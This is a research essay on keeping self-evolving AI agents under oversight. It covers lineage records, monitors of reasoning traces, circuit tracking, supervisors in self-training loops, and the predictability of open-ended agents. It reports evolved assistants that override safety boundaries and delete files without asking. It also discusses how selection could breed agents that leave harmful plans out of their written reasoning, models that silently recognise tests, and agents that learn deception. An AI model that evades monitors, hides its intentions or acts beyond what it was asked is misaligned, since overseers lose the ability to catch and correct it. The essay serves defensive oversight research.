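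Evidence for an edit should come from tasks that weren't used to produce it. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, 2026) compares agents that evolve the text they work from. Dynamic Cheatsheet, one of the methods compared, adds lessons without testing them on separate tasks. It reached 70.7% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, close to the best result. But on WebShop, a shopping benchmark, it scored 0.14, while a plain agent with no lessons scored 0.43. Nguyen's method accepts new text only if it helps on held-out tasks and otherwise goes back to the plain agent. This method did not do significantly worse than the plain agent on any benchmark.

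A good record also helps people find the edit that caused a failure. Suppose the assistant behaved well at version 1 but deletes files without being asked at version 1,000. Testing version 500 shows which half of the lineage to search, and about ten such tests lead to a single edit. If the agent behaves differently from run to run, each version has to be tested many times. The search also finds only one point where the behaviour went wrong, and there may be several. In the study of outdated permissions, one lineage became unsafe, recovered and then became unsafe again.

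The edit that came just before a failure may not be its only cause. The builder can check by removing that edit from the current version and running both versions on the same tasks. Das and colleagues say their own benchmark lacks this comparison. But edits can depend on each other, and 20 edits allow more than a million combinations, so no one can test them all.

Sheth and colleagues doubt that people could trace an agent that explores freely over a long period. Small early differences can grow into large ones, and the builder may be unable to recreate the feedback the agent got from its surroundings. A stored copy solves part of this problem because it restores the agent exactly, but it doesn't restore files the agent deleted. Removing an early edit can also break later edits that rely on it.

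The agent must not be able to edit the record. If OpenClaw's nightly job had also been able to rewrite the file's history, people might have taken much longer than two weeks to find out what happened.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can show what an agent intends to do in a situation that its builders never tested. Das and colleagues examined 480 reasoning traces from Kimi K2.5, taken from evolved assistants and their non-evolving counterparts. Another model, GPT 5.6 Sol, marked each point where the reasoning introduced a risk, such as an unsupported claim or a plan to share private details, and judged whether the reasoning later dealt with it. The evolved assistants left 46.6% of these risks unresolved, compared with 27.8% for the non-evolving ones. The share of traces that overrode a safety boundary was also higher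 for the evolved assistants, at 39.2% compared with 20.8%.

The researchers then built a monitor to stop harmful outputs. One small classifier flags traces in which risks develop in a suspicious way, and a second picks out the relevant passages. GPT 5.6 Sol then judges whether the risk is still active. On 192 traces kept for testing, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs (70.9%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones (9.7%).

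These rates would mean many false alarms in daily use. In the test, 41% of the traces led to harm. If only 1% did, 10,000 tasks would include 100 harmful ones. The monitor would catch about 71 of them and raise about 960 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 15 would be real. The monitor could still serve as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a slower, more careful check.

The monitor caught about nine in ten failures when the assistant had rewritten its standing instructions or its memory procedures, but only 54.8% when it had rewritten its tools. Failures in tools are harder to catch because they may not show up in what the model writes. The file assistant's model can write "I will run the clean-up script" with no plan to delete files, and the script can still delete them unasked, so a monitor for tools has to inspect what the tools do.

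Monitoring is also harder when a model's full reasoning isn't visible. Das and colleagues left Grok 4.3 out of this analysis because its reasoning is encrypted and the visible summary mostly repeats the task. GPT 5.6 Luna provides only short, incomplete summaries. A builder who rents such a model may have to rely on the company that runs it to monitor its reasoning.

Selection could also make the reasoning less informative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates would delete files unasked, and 70 of those mention it in their reasoning. If the monitor flags those 70 and the loop rejects them, the share of harmful candidates falls from 10% to about 3%. This is an improvement, but the monitor can't catch the remaining 30, and the next generation descends partly from them. If their descendants inherit the tendency to leave such plans out of their reasoning, the monitor will miss a larger share of harmful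 candidates each generation, and the falling number of alarms could look like progress.

The written reasoning of leading models is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models do more of their thinking internally, a lack of warning signs in their written reasoning becomes weaker evidence that their plans are safe.

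A builder can reduce the selection problem by keeping the monitor's alarms out of the selection score and using them only to call in a person. People would presumably still discard the versions that triggered alarms, so some selection pressure would remain, but it would act on far fewer candidates.

### Looking inside the model

When an agent's weights change, people could try to track the parts of the network they care about from one version to the next. In *SafeEvo*, Yu and colleagues did this for refusals while giving Llama-3-8B ordinary safety training. In each new version, they searched for a refusal circuit, a small set of neurons that can produce refusals without the others, starting from the previous version's circuit. Circuits from consecutive versions mostly overlapped, but after several rounds of training the overlap with the original model's circuit was only about 60%.

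It isn't clear how much of this comes from the model and how much from the search. Independent searches of a single version gave circuits with an overlap of 26% (the neurons two circuits share, divided by all the neurons in either), which means that two circuits of equal size would have about 41% of their neurons in common. A search that starts from the previous circuit will naturally end near it, even if the model now relies on another one. To track a self-evolving agent, a builder would do better to run a causal test on each version as well. When Yu and colleagues switched off the circuits they had found in three base models that had not yet had safety training, refusals of one set of harmful prompts fell below 1%. If switching off the old circuit in a later version left most refusals in place, the builder would know that circuit was out of date.

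Other tools aim to translate a model's internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method in which one copy of a model learns to describe the model's activations in text and another learns to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Both copies receive more reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This matters for any loop that relies on tests, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

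The training rewards descriptions only for being useful in rebuilding the numbers, not explicitly for being true or easy to understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative during training, and they checked their case studies with independent methods. A builder would have to repeat at least some of these checks whenever the agent's weights changed, because the translator learned from an earlier version of the agent.

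Anthropic's interpretability team, which develops these tools, used to aim for a full account of how a model works. According to Lindsey, it now prioritises research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months, such as detecting harmful intentions that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. According to Smith, Google DeepMind's team had turned away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey thinks the expected decline of written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Tools that describe activations in words can help explain a failure or raise an alarm, but they can't certify that a new version of an agent has kept a preference, because their training doesn't ensure that the descriptions are true.

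They also cover only the model. They could detect the effect of a bad memory, because the model reads the memory, which changes its activations. They would miss the file assistant's script, which deletes files without calling the model.

### A supervisor inside the loop

People can't read everything an agent produces, so Shi and colleagues tested how much review a loop needs and where it helps most. The reviewer in their tests was a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the results are only indirect evidence of what human reviewers could achieve.

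Researchers added a supervisor to Absolute-Zero and to R-Zero, a similar system in which one part invents tasks and another solves them. The supervisor could comment on the task, the plan, the reasoning, the answer, and the result of a program's check of the answer. It pointed out problems but gave no solutions. After each round, a script summarised the comments and added the summary to the agent's instructions for the next round.

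The table shows models' average failure rate on three sets of harmful prompts, so lower is better. A control group was trained with fixed safety instructions and no supervisor.

| Model | Before self-training | Self-training alone | With fixed instructions | With the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute-Zero, 3B coder | 15.6% | 24.1% | 23.5% | 22.5% |
| Absolute-Zero, 7B | 20.9% | 19.7% | 19.6% | 19.1% |
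| Absolute-Zero, 7B coder | 18.2% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 16.2% |
| Absolute-Zero, 14B coder | 13.7% | 15.6% | 15.0% | 13.9% |
| R-Zero, 4B | 20.1% | 16.0% | 14.1% | 10.0% |
| R-Zero, 8B | 19.2% | 12.8% | 11.2% | 7.9% |

The supervisor helped every model, though the smallest one still ended up much less safe than it started. No average score for coding or mathematics fell by more than two points compared with self-training alone.

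The largest gain came on a test of 41 cases in which misleading memories can lead a model to take bad shortcuts, such as giving a refund to a customer who only asked a question. The 8-billion-parameter R-Zero model avoided the shortcuts in 14 cases after self-training alone, 18 with the fixed instructions and 30 with the supervisor. However, the supervisor's instructions included looking for needless compensation of users, which is close to what part of this test measures. The result shows that a supervisor can correct a fault described in its instructions, but it is weaker evidence that a supervisor can correct faults nobody has described.

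Shi and colleagues then removed one kind of comment at a time. Removing comments on the verified results lowered performance across five measures by an average of 14.3%, compared with 6.2% for comments on the reasoning and 1.7% for comments on the answers themselves. Supervision therefore helped most when it started from a result that a program had already checked. This suits mathematics and code, but a program can't check whether a user would have wanted a file kept.

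When each item had a fixed chance of review, most of the benefit came by a review rate of 30% to 40%, and going beyond 80% added very little. This is encouraging because human oversight is expensive, but it applies to faults that recur. If a fault appears in ten items, a reviewer who reads 30% of all items has a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. The edit that removed the file assistant's question happened once, so the same reviewer would have had a 70% chance of missing it.

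### Can anyone predict an open-ended agent?

An open-ended system keeps producing things that are new, without a final goal. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define this from the point of view of an observer who tries to predict what the system will produce. Let $\ell(t, T)$ be the observer's expected error about item $T$ after seeing the first $t$ items. The system is novel if, however much the observer has seen, a harder item always lies further ahead:

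$$\text{for all } t < T, \text{ there is a } T' > T \text{ with } \ell(t, T') > \ell(t, T)$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the past always helps:

$$\ell(t', T) < \ell(t, T) \quad \text{for all } t < t' < T$$

An open-ended system has to meet both conditions. A television that shows random noise fails the first, because an observer soon learns all there is to know about the noise. A television that someone keeps switching between unrelated random channels fails the second, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

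Sheth and colleagues adopt this definition and warn that, because of the novelty condition, an agent will eventually do things that people are less able to predict, whatever they know about it today. A safety check today therefore can't cover the agent's whole future. They add that a fixed reward gives people at least some basis for prediction, since the system will tend towards whatever earns more reward. Most of the agents described so far have a fixed score and are only partly open-ended. Someone who read the file assistant's score carefully, for example, could have predicted that the question would disappear.

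The warning concerns an observer who stops watching at time $t$, but people can keep studying the agent as it changes. Under the learnability condition, a system that nobody could learn from wouldn't count as open-ended for people. Hughes and colleagues also argue that a system must produce knowledge people can understand if it is to be useful and safe, so they give human observers priority.

This reply is weaker than it appears, because the definition doesn't require the observer to keep up. Suppose the error on version $T$ after studying $t$ versions is $T^2/t$. It grows with $T$ and shrinks with $t$, so both conditions hold. Yet the observer still falls further behind. Someone who has studied the first nine versions has an error of about 11 on the tenth, while someone who has studied the first 99 has an error of about 101 on the hundredth.

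AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go. People who study its play do better against it, but as it trained, it kept finding strategies that beat them anyway. Human memory also limits what people can follow. Hughes and colleagues imagine a person reading ever harder encyclopedia articles who eventually begins to forget the earlier ones and can no longer understand the new ones.

Both papers allow for slowing down. Sheth and colleagues say that speed, novelty and safety can't all be maximized at once, and would accept less novelty where failures could be severe. People who need a week to understand each version will fall behind a loop that releases one a day, even if each is easy to learn.

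Unpredictable behaviour isn't always dangerous. People don't need to predict how the file assistant will tidy a folder if a guard checks for approval before every deletion. Prediction matters most for preferences that no guard can check.

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training a separate model on a large collection of experiments with the model under study. People could ask the separate model, for instance, whether the model under study treats users differently once it has guessed who they are, and its answers would come with data to test them. This is still a research plan. With a self-evolving agent, the experiments would describe earlier versions of the agent, so someone would have to keep repeating them.

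### Rewarding agents for being understandable

If understanding matters, a builder could add it to the objective. One measure is how well people predict the agent. A reader studies the lineage record, answers questions about what the new version would do in situations outside the record, and the builder then runs the agent to find out. Let $p$ be the share of correct answers and $s$ the usual rate of task success. The selection score becomes

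$$s + \mu p$$

where $\mu$ is the weight given to predictability. Suppose one version has $s = 0.80$ and $p = 0.95$, and another has $s = 0.90$ and $p = 0.70$. With $\mu = 0.3$, the less predictable version wins by 1.110 to 1.085. It would lose with any weight above 0.4, or under a rule that $p$ must be at least 0.9. As with other preferences, a bonus lets success pay for a loss of understanding, and a limit doesn't.

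An agent can be perfectly predictable and still harmful. An assistant that never asks before deleting anything is easier to predict than one that asks when it is unsure, so rewarding predictability could favour the assistant that never asks. The objective therefore has to include people's other preferences as well as predictability.

The choice of questions matters too. Hughes and colleagues require the observer's measure of error to be fixed in advance, without knowledge of the system, because otherwise an observer could choose a measure that ignores what the system produces. Similarly, an agent that influenced the questions could steer them towards cases where its behaviour is obvious. Even with fair questions, a loop could select versions that behave simply in situations resembling the test and differently elsewhere. And if the builder measured simplicity by the length of an edit, a one-line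 edit would count as simple even if it called a long program stored elsewhere.

Checking readers' predictions against what the agent does is a better test of an explanation than asking them whether it seems clear, because a false explanation should lead to wrong predictions, at least on the questions asked. Ratings of clarity would be easier to game, since a pleasant but false explanation might score well. Sheth and colleagues cite evidence that language models can learn to mislead the people who evaluate them. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that competition encourages agents to adopt deceptive strategies even when they evolve only through text.

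The test is also slow. It takes about 200 questions per version to distinguish a version that readers predict correctly 90% of the time from one they predict correctly 80% of the time. A builder could replace the readers with a language model, but the loop would then select versions that are easy for that model to predict, and these might not be easy for people to predict. With human readers, the test is more practical before an important release than in every round. Using it only before such releases also puts less selection pressure on the agent to look simple. The questions would still have to include one about a file that the user wanted to keep.
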